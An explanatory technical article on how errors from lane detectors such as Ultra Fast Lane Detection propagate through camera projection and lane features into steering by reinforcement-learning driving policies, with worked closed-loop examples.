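# How lane-detection errors affect learned driving policies

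## What is a driving policy built on lane-detection features?

A driving policy built on lane-detection features is a learned function that steers a car using a few numbers about its place in the lane. A separate neural network, the lane detector, locates the lane lines in the camera image, and a short calculation turns their positions into these numbers, called lane features. The policy receives the features instead of the image. The three usual features are the lateral offset (the car's sideways distance from the lane centre, in metres), the heading error (the angle between the car's direction and the lane's direction) and the curvature (how sharply the lane bends).

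Engineers train such policies by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. When the lane detector misplaces a line, the policy steers using an incorrect number and has no image to check it against.

### One control step

Suppose a car is driving 0.3 m to the left of its lane centre. The front camera records an image, and the lane detector marks the left and right lane lines in it. *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection* (Qin, Wang and Li, 2020) introduced one such detector, Ultra Fast Lane Detection (UFLD), which, for each line, picks one horizontal position in each of a fixed set of image rows.

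At this point the lines are still positions in pixels. To get metres, the software projects them onto the road plane: from the camera's focal length, lens distortion, mounting height and tilt, it works out which spot on the road (normally assumed flat) each pixel corresponds to. The lines now lie in the car's own coordinates, x metres ahead and y metres to the left, and a curve through the midpoints between them gives the lane centre. Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, describe that curve by a cubic polynomial:

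y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³

Their network skips the pixel stage and predicts the four coefficients from the image. The lane features are then calculated from the coefficients. c₀ is the sideways distance from the car to the lane centre, which is −0.3 m in the example because the centre lies to the right. The arctangent of c₁ gives the heading error, and 2c₂ is very nearly the curvature when the car points roughly along the lane.

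The policy takes these features, usually together with the car's speed, and returns a steering angle, here a few degrees to the right. The car moves, and the camera records the next image from a slightly different place. This is a closed loop, so errors can build up from one frame to the next. Delays in the loop also matter. On one small robot car in Li and Okhrin's *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2023), image transfer took about 0.2 seconds, long enough for the car to cover 8 cm.

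In *Reinforcement Learning and Deep Learning based Lateral Control for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2018) write the step from image to action as two functions. A perception network computes σ = f₁(o) from the image o, where σ holds the lane features. The policy then computes the action a = f₂(σ, η), where η holds the car's own measurements, such as its speed. A lane-detection error is an error in σ, and its consequences depend on how it changes the output of f₂.

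### The reinforcement-learning terms

The state is everything that determines what happens next, including the car's position, heading and speed, the shape of the road ahead, and the tyres' grip. The part that matters most here is the car's actual position relative to the lane, called the true state. The policy instead receives an observation, which in this case consists of the estimated lane features and the speed. Several papers blur this distinction by using "state" for a vector of perception outputs.

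The policy is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. After every action, the training program computes a reward, a number that rates the result. Li and Okhrin give a reward of −1 when the car collides or leaves the road, and otherwise a weighted sum of closeness to the intended path (0.3), speed (0.6) and heading (0.1). Training aims to maximize the expected sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step until it arrives. With their γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. An episode is one run, from a starting position until some stopping rule applies.

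Partial observability means that the observation leaves out part of the state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formal version, a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the hidden state determines only the probability of each observation. A lane detector fits that description because the same car position can produce a different offset reading when snow covers one line. Different states can also produce the same reading. Li and Okhrin trained a policy to overtake slower cars using only a distance measurement, and the same distance occurs at different phases of the manoeuvre. Versions of the policy with a short memory learned the task, while those without one ended training with rewards near zero.

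Trial and error on this scale needs a simulator. Li and Okhrin trained for 1.5 million steps, and a real car would have left the road many times in the process. They used Duckietown, a platform of small robot cars on model roads, with a matching simulator called Gym-Duckietown. CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, is the common choice for full-sized cars. According to *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced it, the simulator provides the car's exact location and orientation and the share of its footprint that lies in a wrong-way lane.

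*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use CARLA and describes a class of policies that get exact measures, such as lateral offset and heading error, from the simulator itself. These policies steer by lane features but don't use a lane detector, so readers can learn very little about detection errors from their results.

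### Three ways from image to steering

A lane detector can supply input to a hand-written controller. A PID controller computes the steering angle from the car's current deviation from its target path, the running total of that deviation and its rate of change. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans a short trajectory using a model of the vehicle. Much of the closed-loop evidence on lane-detection errors comes from cars with such controllers. It may not apply to a learned policy, because engineers did not specify how the policy responds to a wrong input.

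The feature-based design replaces the controller with a learned policy. Li and colleagues did this in 2018 because MPC and similar methods need a model of the vehicle, which is hard to make accurate when the vehicle is strongly nonlinear. They report that their learned controller outperformed MPC on several simulated tracks. Li and colleagues, Li and Okhrin, and Aghdasian and colleagues each used a purpose-built perception stage rather than UFLD.

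An end-to-end network maps the image to an action with no lane features in between. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate a human driver. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) describes a policy that learned to follow a lane on a real car in a handful of training episodes, with a single camera image as input. The term "end-to-end" is not always used strictly, and Aghdasian and colleagues apply it to a policy that receives the lateral deviation and heading angle alongside the image.

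### Why designers give a policy lane features

The simplest reason to use lane-detection features is that they reduce the number of inputs. A colour image of 480 by 640 pixels holds 921,600 values. Li and Okhrin's feature-based policy takes eight values, while the end-to-end policy they built for comparison takes an image shrunk to 3,072. In their survey, Li and colleagues note that compact physical features are often sufficient for lane keeping, since the task has a clear objective and involves little interaction with other traffic.

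A policy built on lane-detection features should train faster, because it does not have to learn to find lane lines while it learns to steer. Delavari and colleagues write that many researchers find training steadier and quicker to converge when the policy gets some numerical inputs besides the image, but this is a report of experience, not a controlled comparison. *Learning to Drive in a Day* also shows that learning from images need not be slow.

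Transfer from simulator to road is probably the strongest argument for this design. Li and Okhrin trained their policy on one circular track in the Gazebo simulator, then moved it unchanged to Gym-Duckietown and to real robot cars, adjusting only the parameters of the perception module. That module used classical image processing (colour thresholds, edge detection and line fitting) rather than a neural lane detector. On six real track set-ups with varying lane colours and widths, a human never had to step in because the policy had left the road, but had to do so 24 times in total with the end-to-end policy.

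But Li and Okhrin also tested a version of the feature-based design that used a neural network to estimate the offset and angle, and it needed human help 14 times. They attribute this to the network's training images, few of which showed the car near the far edge of the left lane. Separating perception from control is therefore not enough to ensure transfer, because the perception module has to transfer too. Feature-based policies also don't always perform better than image-based ones. On simulated snowy roads, the image-based policy of Aghdasian and colleagues tracked the lane centre with a root-mean-square error of 0.23 m, against 0.27 m for their feature-based policy, although the two policies differ in too many other respects to attribute the gap to the features alone.

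### Where detector output can enter a learned system

While the car is driving, lane-detection errors matter most in the observation, where they make the policy choose an action suited to a position the car is not in. In Li and Okhrin's policy, the same error enters twice. During training, two of the eight inputs came from a reference path supplied by the simulator. There is no reference path on the road, so those two inputs repeat the offset and angle that the perception module already supplies to two others.

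Detector output can also feed the reward, where errors train the policy towards the wrong goal. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) rewards lane centring with 40 × (1.5 − offset) points when the car is within 1.5 m of the lane centre, and none beyond. If a detector supplied that offset with a constant 0.2 m error to one side, the reward would peak 0.2 m off centre and the policy would learn to drive there. Errors scattered evenly around the truth would do less harm because they would flatten the peak without moving it. Reward errors can affect end-to-end policies too. The policy in *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) works from images, but its reward depends on lateral and heading error.

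The rule that ends a training episode often depends on lane position too. Delavari and colleagues list studies that end the episode when the car strays beyond a tolerance such as 2–3 m, and others that end it when the car crosses a lane marking. A detector error would cut good runs short or let bad ones continue, which would change the situations the policy practises. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) ends an episode only after one continuous second off the road or three in the wrong lane, so a single misread frame would not end it. The choice of rule can also affect learning speed. In *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016), a simulated car learned fastest with no such rule and slowest with two combined.

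In a simulator, designers can protect the reward and the stopping rule from lane-detection errors by computing both from the true state. In *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the policy receives a processed camera image, while the simulator's record of the car's position determines the reward and when the episode ends. Training on a real road has this protection only if a separate instrument measures the car's position.

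The last entry point is a safety check that inspects each action before the car carries it out. In reinforcement learning, this check is often called a shield. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) tests one on a simplified lane-keeping task in which the policy only steers and fails if the car drives off the edge of the road. If the check gets the car's position from a lane detector, a detection error can make it block a safe action or allow a dangerous one. If the policy uses the same detector, both will be wrong at the same time.

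### Perception errors and decision errors

A steering error can come from the lane detector or from the policy's decision, and the two look the same from outside the car. Suppose again that the car is 0.3 m left of centre, and the policy steers further left. If the lane features put the car 0.3 m right of centre, the policy responded correctly to a false position, so this is a perception error. If the features correctly put the car left of centre, the policy made a poor decision.

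One way to separate perception errors from control errors is to run the same controller on the true state and then on the perception output. Li and Okhrin did this with a hand-designed proportional-derivative (PD) controller. They regard it as near-optimal when it uses exact values from the simulator. It performed poorly on the output of their perception module, which they attribute to the uncertainty in that output. The module's root-mean-square error was between 0.046 and 0.067 m on a road 0.23 m wide, or 20 to 29% of the width.

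Yet their learned policy stayed in its lane using estimates from the same module. So the test traces the hand-designed controller's trouble to perception, but how much a given error affects driving also depends on the controller. The hand-designed controller multiplies the change in heading error between successive readings by five, which would turn any jitter in the estimates into steering.

A policy can also drive badly because it was trained on the wrong objective. Fernandes and colleagues at first penalised distance from the lane centre and gave no reward for speed. Their policy learned to crash as quickly as possible, since ending the episode avoided further penalties. The positions used to calculate those penalties came from the simulator, so a better lane detector would not have fixed the problem.

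## How does Ultra Fast Lane Detection find lane lines, and where does it fail?

Ultra Fast Lane Detection (UFLD) divides a fixed set of image rows into narrow cells. In each row, the network picks the cell that contains each lane line, or "no line". Qin and colleagues designed it in 2020 as an alternative to detectors that label every pixel, which ran slowly and struggled when traffic or glare hid the markings.

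### One choice per line and row

Qin and colleagues call the fixed rows row anchors. Their harder test was CULane, a benchmark of 133,235 images from city streets and highways. For CULane they used 28 row anchors, one every 10 pixels from row 260 to row 530 of an image 540 pixels high, and split each row into 150 cells. The output has four slots, for the two lines that bound the car's own lane and the next line out on each side. For every slot and row, the network computes 151 scores, one for each cell and one for "no line".

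UFLD computes 4 × 28 × 151, or about 17,000, numbers per image. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel as background or as one of four lines, computes 288 × 800 × 5, or about 1.15 million. The time saving is smaller because both networks must first extract features from the image. On TuSimple, a benchmark of highway images, a segmentation network took 25.3 milliseconds per image, while UFLD took 3.2 with the same type of feature extractor.

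The network uses features from the whole image to choose each point on a lane line. If a truck covers a line, the network can still infer its position from the other lines, the shape of the road and the direction of other cars. But the output has the same form whether the line was visible or the network inferred it.

### What the training rewards

Training adjusts the network to reduce a sum of penalties, called losses. The main one is the classification loss:

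L_cls = Σᵢ Σⱼ CE(Pᵢⱼ, Tᵢⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the network's prediction for line i in row j, and Tᵢⱼ is the correct choice. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct choice. This loss does not depend on how far the wrong cells are from the correct one. If the correct cell gets a probability of 0.6, the penalty is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to the neighbouring cell or to one at the far side of the image.

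Two further losses encode what lane lines usually look like. The similarity loss compares the predictions for neighbouring rows, because a line is continuous:

L_sim = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖Pᵢⱼ − Pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁‖₁

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. If the network puts all its probability into one cell per row, the loss is the same whether the lane shifts by one cell or fifty from one row to the next, because the two predictions don't overlap in either case. The loss is therefore lower when the probabilities spread over several cells and overlap from row to row.

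The shape loss penalises bends. It uses the estimated position of the line in three successive rows:

L_shp = Σᵢ Σⱼ |(Locᵢⱼ − Locᵢ,ⱼ₊₁) − (Locᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Locᵢ,ⱼ₊₂)|

Positions 40, 42 and 44 incur no penalty, while 40, 42 and 47 incur a penalty of 3. Qin and colleagues justify this penalty by noting that most lane lines are straight, and that perspective makes even a curved line look straight over most of its length.

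Ultra Fast Lane Detection also includes in its total loss a segmentation loss from an extra branch of the network, and removes that branch after training so that it doesn't slow detection. Most of the accuracy gain on TuSimple came from the row-by-row design, which raised accuracy (the share of line points in the right place) from 92.84% to 95.64%. Adding the similarity and shape losses raised it to 95.96%, and adding the extra branch raised it to 96.06%.

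### From cell probabilities to a position

UFLD converts the scores for the cells into probabilities that add up to one, leaving out the "no line" score. It then takes their average position:

Loc = Σₖ k · Probₖ

Suppose the real line is at cell 40 and gets a probability of 0.6, while a road seam at cell 60 gets 0.4. The estimated position is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48, where there is neither a line nor a seam. CULane's original images are 1,640 pixels wide, so each cell covers about 10.9 pixels and the 8-cell error is about 87 pixels. Choosing the most probable cell would have given the correct position.

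The 2020 paper describes both methods and presents the average as better, since it can fall between two cells and lets the shape loss adjust the position smoothly. The average scored only slightly higher on TuSimple, 95.87% against 95.77%. The released code also contains both methods. Goooyi (2023) quotes the relevant functions in *Culane和TUSimple在generate_lines()时逻辑不一致?*, a question to the developers on the project's code repository. With the setting "rel", the functions average over all cells, not just those near the peak. The CULane function defaults to "abs", which makes it take the most probable cell. The same trained network can therefore output cell 48 or cell 40 depending on this setting.

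The 2022 paper's formula also averages over all cells. An implementation that averaged only over the cells next to the peak would return about 40 in this example, so engineers should check the decoding function in the release they use.

Because the code leaves out the "no line" score when it calculates a line's position, the output doesn't include the probability that there was no line. Suppose "no line" gets 0.3, cell 40 gets 0.4 and cell 60 gets 0.3. The code keeps the row because cell 40 has the highest single score, then rescales the probabilities for cells 40 and 60 and reports cell 48.6.

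### What the 2022 version changed

Row anchors work badly for lines that are nearly horizontal in the image, as the lines of neighbouring lanes often are. *Ultra Fast Deep Lane Detection with Hybrid Anchor Driven Ordinal Classification* (Qin, Zhang and Li, 2022) shows that if a line meets a row at angle θ, a small location error grows by a factor of 1/sin θ. The factor is 1.15 at 60 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees.

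The second version, UFLDv2, therefore uses column anchors for the two outer lines, choosing a height in each of a set of columns. It keeps row anchors for the two lines beside the car, which a lane-keeping policy needs most. With ResNet-18, the smaller of two feature extractors, the mixed system scored 74.70 on CULane, against 66.09 for rows alone and 57.29 for columns alone. Part of the gap between rows alone and the mixed system comes from a stricter rule for discarding short lines. The 2020 version scored 68.4 under the original rule.

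UFLDv2 also uses the order of the cells, which is what "ordinal classification" in its title means. A new expectation loss penalises the distance between the average position and the true one. In the seam example, this penalty would push the average from 48 back towards 40. Adding the loss raised the CULane score from 74.18 to 74.70. A plain classifier that took the most probable cell scored 67.24, which suggests that most of the improvement came from averaging. If so, averaging is the step that helps most on ordinary images, although it can also place a line at an empty spot.

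A separate output now predicts whether the line exists at each anchor, replacing the "no line" class. The total loss no longer includes the similarity and shape losses.

### Scores by road condition

CULane scores are computed on recorded images, so they don't measure how UFLD performs when a learned policy or hand-designed controller uses it to steer a car. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of reported lines that match a real one) with recall (the share of real lines found). A reported line matches a real one if, when both are drawn 30 pixels wide, their overlap is more than half of the area they cover together. An upright line can therefore be almost 10 pixels off to one side and still match.

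The table sets the ResNet-34 models of both UFLD versions beside a recent detector that Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GFSR*, describe.

| CULane condition | UFLD, 2020 | UFLDv2, 2022 | GFSR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.7 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| Crowded | 70.2 | 74.9 | 80.2 |
| Night | 66.7 | 70.6 | 76.6 |
| No line | 44.4 | 49.0 | 55.4 |
| Shadow | 69.3 | 75.3 | 83.5 |
| Arrow markings | 85.7 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
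| Dazzling light | 59.5 | 65.7 | 76.0 |
| Curve | 69.5 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| All conditions | 72.3 | 75.9 | 81.5 |
| False lines at crossroads | 2,037 | 1,864 | 880 |

UFLD performs worst in the "no line" condition, where the markings are missing or invisible and the detector has to infer where they would be. GFSR still scores only 55.4 there. Scores on curves improved by less than one point between the two UFLD versions. Scores also vary slightly between copies of the network. Ecosyste.ms' *Ultra-Fast-Lane-Detection*, which reproduces the project's documentation, lists 69.7 for the released ResNet-18 model, while the paper reports 68.4.

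Speed was UFLD's main advantage. The 2020 version processed 322.5 images per second with ResNet-18 and 175.4 with ResNet-34 on a GTX 1080Ti graphics card. Qin and colleagues report 330 and 165 for UFLDv2, using larger images and a newer card. Without a graphics card, UFLDv2 processed 8 to 15 images per second at full resolution. It reached 36 on a Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and vehicles.

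Current detectors are clearly more accurate than either version of UFLD. GFSR had the highest CULane score in Wang and colleagues' comparison, 81.5, and processed 102 images per second, against 145 for UFLDv2. Recent gains are often small. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026) reports changes to an existing detector that raised its score from 78.95 to 79.09.

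Placing lane lines precisely is still hard. GFSR scores 81.5 when the evaluation requires the usual 50% overlap, but 65.0 when it requires 75%. On curves the score falls from 77.7 to 50.5, and at 90% overlap it is below 7. A policy that steers by lane features needs accurate positions, so the 50% score overstates how well current detectors meet that need.

### Other families of lane detector

*Breaking Down Monocular Ambiguity* (2025) sorts lane detectors into four families by how they represent a line: segmentation, anchor-based, keypoint-based and curve-based. Ultra Fast Lane Detection (UFLD) is anchor-based. A detector's family affects the kind of mistake that reaches the driving policy.

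Segmentation detectors label pixels, group them into lines, and fit a curve to each group. Two typical errors are putting pixels in the wrong group and letting stray pixels pull the fitted curve sideways, both illustrated in *Focus on Local* (Qu, 2021). Keypoint detectors find separate points and join them into lines, so they can also link points from different lines.

Curve-based detectors predict the coefficients of an equation. The predicted line is always smooth, but Wang and colleagues warn that a small coefficient error can grow along the curve. In a cubic curve measured in metres, such as the one Aghdasian and colleagues use, an error of 0.00001 in the cubic term's coefficient moves the line by 1 cm at 10 m and by 1.25 m at 50 m.

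Many anchor-based detectors, including GFSR, start with whole candidate lines across the image, shift points along them to fit the lane lines, and then choose among overlapping candidates. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 between an earlier detector's confidence in a candidate and how well it fitted the real line, so the detector could discard a better-fitting candidate. Their changes raised the correlation to 0.69.

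These differences are mostly in the output format. In *Lane2Seq*, Zhou (2024) trained a single network that can return a segmentation outline, a series of points or curve coefficients, depending on which is requested.

### Failures that follow from UFLD's design

The 2020 version can miss a line even when it gives the line a higher probability than "no line". This happens because the code compares "no line" with each cell separately. If "no line" gets 0.4 and two neighbouring cells get 0.3 each, the code drops the row, although the two cells add up to 0.6. The CULane code also discards any line with fewer than three points. UFLDv2 avoids the cell-by-cell comparison by predicting whether a line exists in a separate output, but that output can still be wrong.

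Software that reads UFLD's output must not treat an empty slot as a real line, because it would then pass a meaningless position to the policy. On TuSimple, UFLD's false-positive rate was 19.05% when the evaluation files included empty slots as lines full of invalid points, and 3.06% when they left those slots out.

The model can also put a line in the wrong slot. The slot is the only indication of which line it is, so an accurate detection in the wrong slot produces a large error. For example, a car in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has lines 1.75 m to its left and right. If the left slot holds the next line out, 5.25 m away, the calculated lane centre moves 1.75 m to the left. If both slots hold lines that are one place too far left, it moves by a full lane width. The risk is highest when the car crosses a line, because the correct slot for every line changes at once.

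Errors from the grid are smaller but more regular. Picking the most probable cell rounds the lane position to the nearest cell, which can shift it by up to 5.5 pixels on CULane. Narrower cells reduce this error but make it harder to pick the right one. In 2020, Qin and colleagues tried 25, 50, 100 and 200 cells on TuSimple and settled on 100.

The code that Goooyi quotes contains another small discrepancy. The TuSimple function places a line at the centre of its cell, while the CULane function places it nearly half a cell further right. If a vehicle's software used the wrong function, both lines, and therefore the lane centre, would shift in the same direction in every frame.

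The most deceptive failure is a plausibly shaped line in the wrong place. The shape loss is zero for any straight line, including one along a seam or the edge of a shadow. The network also learns which lane layouts are common. With only simple changes to the training images, UFLDv2 reached nearly 100% accuracy on those images but did poorly on new ones, so its designers added random shifts of the images and their lane lines. On an unusual road, a network that relies on common layouts may predict an ordinary lane that isn't there, and that lane would pass a smoothness check.

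The format gives each line only one position per row, so it can't represent a line that crosses the same row twice, as on a hairpin bend. UFLDv2 keeps the lower crossing, so the detected line is shorter than the real one. Wang and colleagues add that row-based detectors have trouble keeping a line continuous across rows when something covers part of it.

Finally, UFLD processes each image separately, so a line that was clearly visible a tenth of a second earlier has no influence on the current estimate. If the seam in the earlier example loses its 0.4 probability in the next frame, the reported line jumps from cell 48 to cell 40 even though the car has hardly moved. Later detectors, including the one in *Breaking Down Monocular Ambiguity*, use the changes between successive images. Engineers who use UFLD have to add tracking themselves.

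### From image points to lane features

The seriousness of a pixel error depends on the row in which it occurs. The figures below are a calculation for an assumed camera, not measurements. The camera is level, 1.5 m above a flat road, with a focal length f of 1,000 pixels. For a point r rows below the horizon and s pixels to the right of the image centre, the distance ahead x and the distance to the left y are:

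x = f · h / r

y = −h · s / r

where h is the camera's height.

| | Near row | Far row |
|---|---|---|
| Rows below the horizon | 250 | 30 |
| Distance ahead | 6 m | 50 m |
| One pixel sideways | 0.6 cm | 5 cm |
| One UFLD cell (10.9 pixels) | 6.6 cm | 55 cm |
| The 8-cell seam error | 0.52 m | 4.4 m |

Suppose again that the car is 0.3 m left of the centre of a straight lane and parallel to it. The midpoint between the two lines is 50 pixels right of the image centre in the near row and 6 pixels right in the far row. Both offsets convert to y = −0.3 m. Fitting a curve through these midpoints and others between them gives the three lane features.

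The near rows mostly determine the lateral offset, and the far rows strongly affect the curvature. If the seam error affects only one line, and only in the far row, the midpoint there moves by 2.2 m. A quadratic curve through midpoints at 6, 28 and 50 m would then make the straight road look like a bend with a radius of about 220 m. A one-cell error in the same place would produce a radius of about 1,800 m.

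Converting image points to road positions also depends on the camera's angle and the shape of the road. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, warns that the projection can give wrong positions even when the detection in the image is right. *GLane3D* (2025) describes the same problem and detects lines directly in three dimensions.

If the car brakes and its nose dips by just half a degree while the software still assumes a level camera, every road point appears about 9 pixels higher in the image, and the software places it too far away. A point 6 m ahead seems to be 6.2 m ahead, and one 50 m ahead seems to be 70.5 m ahead. Sideways distances stretch in the same proportion, so a line 1.75 m to the left seems to be 1.81 m to the left at the nearer point and 2.47 m at the farther one.

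If a half-degree dip occurs while the car is centred and both lines are visible, the lines appear to spread apart equally and the lane centre stays where it is. If UFLD misses the right line and the software estimates the centre from the left one, the lane seems to turn left by about 0.6 degrees, although the car is driving parallel to it. On a bend, the same dip makes the curvature calculated from the point 50 m ahead about 29% too low.

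## How does a wrong lane estimate become a wrong steering command?

A policy steers towards the lane centre that the detector reports, so a constant detection error makes the car settle to one side of the real centre. The car's distance from the real centre depends on the policy as well as the detector, because the policy determines how sharply the car steers for each centimetre of offset or degree of heading error. A lasting error moves the car much further than an error of the same size that changes with every image.

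### The perception error model

Engineers can study these effects without simulating a camera or a neural network. They take the true state, add an error and give the result to the policy. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define this perception error model as:

W̃ = W + E

R = DP(W + E)

W is the real surroundings, E the error and W̃ the surroundings as perceived. DP is the driving policy and R its response. They built the model for detecting other road users and tested it with Apollo, an open-source driving program, so their results don't concern a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The definition carries over to lanes directly:

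detected offset = e + b

detected heading error = ψ + c

Here e is the car's true lateral offset and ψ is its true heading error, both positive to the left. The detector's errors are b and c.

The method needs little compute, but its results are only as good as the error statistics. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that standard detection scores don't measure how long an error lasts, and that one policy may handle an error well while another handles it badly. A realistic lane model therefore has to reproduce the timing of errors as well as their size.

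| Error type | Example with a lane detector | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | The camera points 1° away from its assumed direction | The same b and c in every image |
| Frame-to-frame noise | A line flickers between neighbouring cells | New random b and c in every image |
| Persistent error | The detector follows a road seam for two seconds | b and c that hold or change slowly |
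| Dropout | Glare hides both lines | Whatever value the software substitutes |
| Delay | The network takes a long time to process an image | Correct values from an earlier moment |
| Neighbouring line | The next line out appears in the slot for the car's own line | A jump in b of half a lane width |

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, describe perception errors with three mathematical forms: random switching between working and failed perception, Gaussian noise, and a bias of limited size. They put all three into a loop with a hand-designed controller, whose output is the perceived deviation multiplied by a gain K. The same gain multiplies the noise and the bias, so the controller can't respond to a real deviation without also responding to the errors. (They also derive stability conditions, which belong to the later section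 on formal limits.)

### The closed loop on a straight road

Let v be the car's speed, L its wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and δ the angle of the front wheels, positive to the left. For small angles, a simple model of the car gives:

e′ = vψ

ψ′ = vδ/L

The prime means "rate of change". A car that points left of the lane direction moves left, and a car with its wheels turned left turns left. Near the lane centre, the policy behaves approximately like this:

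δ = −k₁(e + b) − k₂(ψ + c)

The gain k₁ is the steering per metre of detected offset, and k₂ is the steering per radian of detected heading error. The minus signs make the policy steer right when the readings show the car too far left.

Once the car has settled, neither e nor ψ changes. The first equation then requires ψ = 0, and the second requires δ = 0. Putting both into the policy's equation leaves k₁(e + b) + k₂c = 0, so:

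e = −b − (k₂/k₁)c

Suppose k₁ is 0.05 radians per metre and k₂ is 0.6. The detector places the car 0.2 m too far left (b = 0.2 m) and estimates its heading as 1° too far left (c = 0.0175 radians). The ratio k₂/k₁ is 12 m, so the car settles at −0.2 − 12 × 0.0175 = −0.41 m, or 0.41 m right of the centre. There the policy receives an offset of −0.21 m, which produces 0.6° of left steering, and a heading error of 1°, which produces 0.6° of right steering, so the two cancel and the car drives straight.

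In this example, one degree of heading error therefore moves the car slightly further off centre than 0.2 m of offset error does. If the heading error had the opposite sign, the two errors would almost cancel and the car would settle within 1 cm of the centre, even though both readings would still be wrong.

The result does not depend on speed or wheelbase, but both affect how soon the car reaches it. A car with a 2.7 m wheelbase completes more than 90% of the shift within 25 m of travel, which takes one second at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The model leaves out tyre slip and the limits of the steering system, so it is reliable only for gentle corrections.

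### How much room the car has

A centred car touches a lane line once it has moved sideways by half the difference between the lane's width and its own. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) calculates this distance as 0.735 m for a Toyota RAV4, mirrors included, on a US highway. The paper uses it to judge attacks on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that steers with a hand-designed controller, model predictive control (MPC). *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) applies the same limit and gives the lane width as 3.6 m, which implies a car 2.13 m wide.

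The 0.41 m offset uses 56% of that distance and leaves 0.33 m on the right for other errors. For local roads, Sato, Shen and colleagues allow only 0.285 m, so the same car would be over the line. The limit also varies with the vehicle. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) gives 0.668 m for a Tesla Model 3 in a 3.5 m lane in the CARLA simulator.

### What is different about a learned policy

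An engineer chooses k₁ and k₂ for a hand-designed controller. In a learned policy, they are local derivatives, which measure how much the steering changes for a small change in one input while the others stay fixed. If raising the detected offset by 0.1 m changes the steering by −0.005 radians, k₁ is 0.05 at that point. k₁ and k₂ can differ at another speed, or half a metre further from the centre.

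The policy's gains strongly affect how far detector errors move the car. If training produced a policy with half the offset gain k₁ and the same heading gain k₂, the ratio k₂/k₁ would double to 24 m, and the same detector errors would move the car 0.62 m instead of 0.41 m. A later section covers the measured sensitivity of trained policies.

A learned policy may also steer slightly to one side when both readings are zero. If that steering is δ₀, the settled position becomes:

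e = δ₀/k₁ − b − (k₂/k₁)c

Half a degree of unwanted steering would move the car by 0.17 m. Trained policies do make this kind of error. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained policies to follow another car using exact measurements. With a reward based on the squared error, the policy settled 0.27 m from its target distance, although a numerical optimiser using the same reward came within a thousandth of a millimetre. Using the absolute error instead cut the policy's error to 0.003 m but made the acceleration less smooth. Adding a penalty for accumulated error kept the driving smooth and brought the error below 0.01 m.

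Hand-designed controllers use accumulated error too. The controller in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) treats road curvature as a disturbance that builds up over time, which almost eliminates the steady tracking error in bends. But this kind of correction can't remove a bias in the detected offset. It keeps adjusting the steering until e + b is zero, which leaves the car at e = −b. In the example above, it would cancel the effect of the heading bias and reduce the error from 0.41 m to 0.2 m. The remaining 0.2 m would not appear in the detector's readings.

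### Curvature errors and linked errors

In a bend, the car must hold some steering even when it is centred. *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018) describes a hand-designed controller that adds a steering term calculated from the curvature. A learned policy that receives curvature as an input can learn to do the same. If it adds the geometrically correct amount, L times the curvature, a curvature error d moves the car's settled position by Ld/k₁. With the values used here, falsely detecting a bend of 220 m radius on a straight road would move the car by 0.25 m.

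Such an error usually comes with errors in the other lane features, because all three come from the same fitted curve. In the previous section's example, a seam shifted the far midpoint by 2.2 m and produced this imaginary bend. If the shift is to the left, a quadratic curve through the three midpoints, extended back to the car, puts the lane centre 0.38 m to the left of its real position. At the car, the curve also points 4.4° to the right before it bends left.

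The false offset moves the car 0.38 m left and the false curvature another 0.25 m left, while the false heading moves it 0.93 m right. If the error persists, the car settles 0.3 m to the right, on the opposite side from the seam. Testing the policy by changing one feature at a time would not reveal this result.

### Why noise does less harm than persistent error

Steering changes the car's heading, and heading then changes its position. If the error is positive in one image and negative in the next, much of its effect on the heading cancels before the car has moved sideways. When the errors in successive images are independent and average zero, the spread of the car's position is approximately:

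σₑ = σ × √(k₁vΔt / 2k₂)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the offset error and Δt is the time between images. At 25 m/s and 20 images per second, the car covers 1.25 m between images, and the square root is 0.23. Noise of 0.2 m in the detected offset therefore moves the car by about 5 cm. If errors of the same size typically last about a second, this rises to about 17 cm. A constant error of 0.2 m moves the car by 20 cm.

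Noise still makes the steering jitter, because each 0.2 m error turns the front wheels by about 0.6°. It can also leave a steady offset if its average isn't zero or if a learned policy responds more strongly to errors on one side than on the other. The average can differ from zero when, for example, a seam always lies on the same side of the line.

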